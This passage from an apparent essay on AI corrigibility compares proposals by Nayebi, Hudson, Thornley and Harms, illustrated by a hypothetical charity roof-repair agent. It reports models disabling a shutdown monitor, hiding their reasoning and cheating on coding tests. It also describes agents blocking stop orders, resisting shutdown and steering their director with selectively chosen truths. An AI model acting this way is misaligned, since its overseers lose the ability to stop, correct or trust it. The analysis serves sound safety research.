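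Nayebi's scheme partly avoids the problem because deference depends on what the agent does rather than on what happens next. The agent scores exactly +1 for any proposal if it waits for an answer, so these proposals tie. The aims that depend on predictions have finite weights, so the agent can trade small amounts of them for other aims. Suppose the task reward runs from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and low impact has a weight of 210. The agent won't accept an extra 0.1 of impact for any task reward, since it would lose 21 and gain at most 20. It may accept an extra 0.05, since it would lose only 10.5.

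Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up to a fixed minimum or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up would make the agent avoid trivial impacts as firmly as moderate ones, which recreates the phone-line problem. A threshold would allow small harms. Designers probably have to accept some threshold and decide which risks to the higher aims are too small to matter.

### Making the task indifferent to the order

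Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gets obedience without ranking it above the task. He lets the agent refuse any stop order or change of goal at no cost, then pays it as though it had refused even when it accepts. A small bonus, δ, goes to accepting:

reward = value of the action if the agent refuses + δ if it accepts.

"Value" here means the agent's estimate of how well the action serves its original goal. The invented numbers below show the effect at the charity when the bonus is 1.

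| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mends roofs, refuses any stop order | 30 | 30 |
| Mends roofs, accepts any stop order | 12 | 31 |
| Blocks the director's messages first, would refuse | 28 | 28 |
| Blocks the director's messages first, would accept | 28 | 29 |

The agent mends roofs under both goals, but it stops when told only under the transformed one. A tiny bonus is enough because no other incentive opposes it. As with neutrality, what later principals would gain counts equally on both sides, so it can't affect the choice. The agent also has no reason to protect its goal for the future, because it cares only about its immediate reward, which it receives when it chooses an action.

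Hudson proves that, until the first order arrives, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that simply pursued it. What happens after the order is less reassuring for April's director, because the agent plans as if nobody will ever stop it. If writing handover notes lowers its score by 2 and the notes would be worth 12 after a stop, it counts only the −2 and doesn't write them. It also opens all ten roofs at once if that is the quickest way to finish. Hudson answers that designers can put safe stopping into the original goal, for instance by rewarding up-to-date notes for their own sake. He also notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking orders if blocking has no downside for it, so disrupting the channels must set it back at least slightly.

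Hudson's tests support the basic mechanism. On a small board where one tile could trigger a shutdown, agents with the transformed goal usually did what he intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. He also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. Adding the transformed goal to the prompt reduced this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about as often, because Hudson left the original goal of passing the tests in place. The models were following a description of the transformed goal, so the experiment doesn't show that training would instil it.

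Hudson also criticises Thornley's neutral agents for treating a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. His own agent goes further in one respect, because it plans without considering the chance that it will be stopped.

### Whose order counts

An agent that puts stop orders first must be able to recognise one. Hudson's agents accept orders only through *designated channels*. One of his boards had a second shutdown signal outside those channels, and he wanted the agent to disable it. Such an agent may therefore resist an outsider who tries to stop it. Hudson warns that whoever controls the designated channels could use a broadly useful AI for private ends, and suggests company commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to control who has access.

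A channel identifies where a message came from, but not whether the sender had the right to send it. Suppose the trustees suspend the director on Monday, and on Tuesday she orders a shutdown from an account that nobody has closed. An agent that trusts the channel will shut down. One could instead ask the agent to work out who is in charge, but an agent that wants to serve a later director would then have a motive to find fault with the current director's authority.

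Nayebi's game has one human, and Benavoli and colleagues' ranking handles one command at a time, so neither covers a director who says "stop" while the chair of trustees says "carry on". The charity could let any recognised principal stop the agent but require all of them to agree before anyone restarts or deletes it. This gives each principal a veto, which a hostile trustee could use to halt the repairs. If the agent only suspends itself, the others can settle the dispute and restart it in a week, but if stopping is permanent, one person's veto could deprive every later principal of the agent.

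### Harms's case against mixed goals

Harms thinks designers shouldn't combine obedience with other goals. In his interview with Wiblin, he discussed the older plan of building a corrigible agent that also pursues something useful, such as curing cancer. The interview's summary calls this "fragile and hard", because the useful goal gives the agent reasons to undermine its own corrigibility. In *0. CAST*, he complains that the leading AI companies aim for a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

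Ranking obedience strictly above every other aim solves part of the problem, because the agent's wish to finish the roofs then can't outweigh an order to stop, however strong the wish. But the agent still gains by finding cases that the higher aim doesn't cover. If the director writes "I think we should wind this up", an agent that wants to finish the roofs has a reason to read that as a remark rather than an order. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a case in which an agent provably meets all the 2015 requirements and is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

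Developers also have to give the agent this ranking. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if the training examples don't record whether anyone had ordered a stop, the agent will learn whichever response was more common and come to prefer or avoid shutdown in general. They would rather build in the ranking and train only the preferences about the task. Current models don't reliably follow the rankings they are given. Developers generally intend the system prompt, which sets a model's standing instructions, to take precedence over the user's messages. Yet in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

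Making corrigibility the only goal, as Harms proposes, removes the lower-ranked aims that would lead an agent to exploit such gaps. It doesn't settle the conflict between principals, since the refusal under Harms's own measure came from corrigibility towards later principals. Harms had hoped that an almost corrigible agent would help its makers correct its remaining flaws, so that small errors in training would shrink over time. In November 2025 he listed his metaphor for this, a basin that draws agents towards corrigibility, among the serious flaws in his proposal.

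### Warning before stopping

An agent can obey a stop command and still explain the consequences, like the good assistant in Harms's comparison. When the order arrives, the charity's agent could suspend work and tell the director that the shutdown is permanent, that two roofs are open, and that her successor may want the project back. It would then ask her to confirm the order, and if she did, it would shut down.

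Whether the agent should question a stop order before obeying it depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose one stop order in ten is a mistake that would do the charity 30 units of harm, and the hour spent asking does 1 unit. If asking catches the mistakes, it prevents 3 units of harm on average, so it is worth the delay. But if the director is stopping the work because a roofer has just fallen, an hour's delay may do far more than 3 units of harm, and the agent should stop at once and explain afterwards. One question is usually enough, as it was in Heitzig and Potham's model.

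The agent also needs a rule for what to do when it asks the director to confirm a stop order and she doesn't answer. If it keeps working until she confirms, she has to give the order twice, and an agent that would rather continue can do so whenever she is too busy to answer. If it pauses while it waits and treats no answer as a yes, her first order is enough.

Nayebi's ranking gives the agent little reason to issue a fair warning. An agent that says nothing tells no lies, so it fully satisfies the truthfulness aim. Its reason to speak must come from a lower-ranked aim, usually the task, which rewards whichever true statements lead the director to choose what serves the task best. The agent could tell her that rain is due on Thursday and leave out that a contractor has offered to cover both roofs for £400. Nayebi argues that the low-impact aim blocks true but misleading statements that push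 people towards irreversible outcomes, but a statement that persuades the director to let the agent carry on may not push her towards one.

A warning becomes pressure when the agent chooses its contents for their effect on the director's answer. The agent also applies pressure if it repeats the warning after she has confirmed the order, or points to a danger it created by opening too many roofs. One test is whether the agent would volunteer the same kind of fact if it made her more likely to stop. The trustees can make a rule against pressure easier to enforce by writing a standard warning form in advance. The form might always state what the stop would destroy, what a successor could recover, the cheapest way to make the site safe, and what the charity would save by stopping. The agent would fill it in once and file a copy for April's director, who could then see what March's director knew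 when she gave the order.
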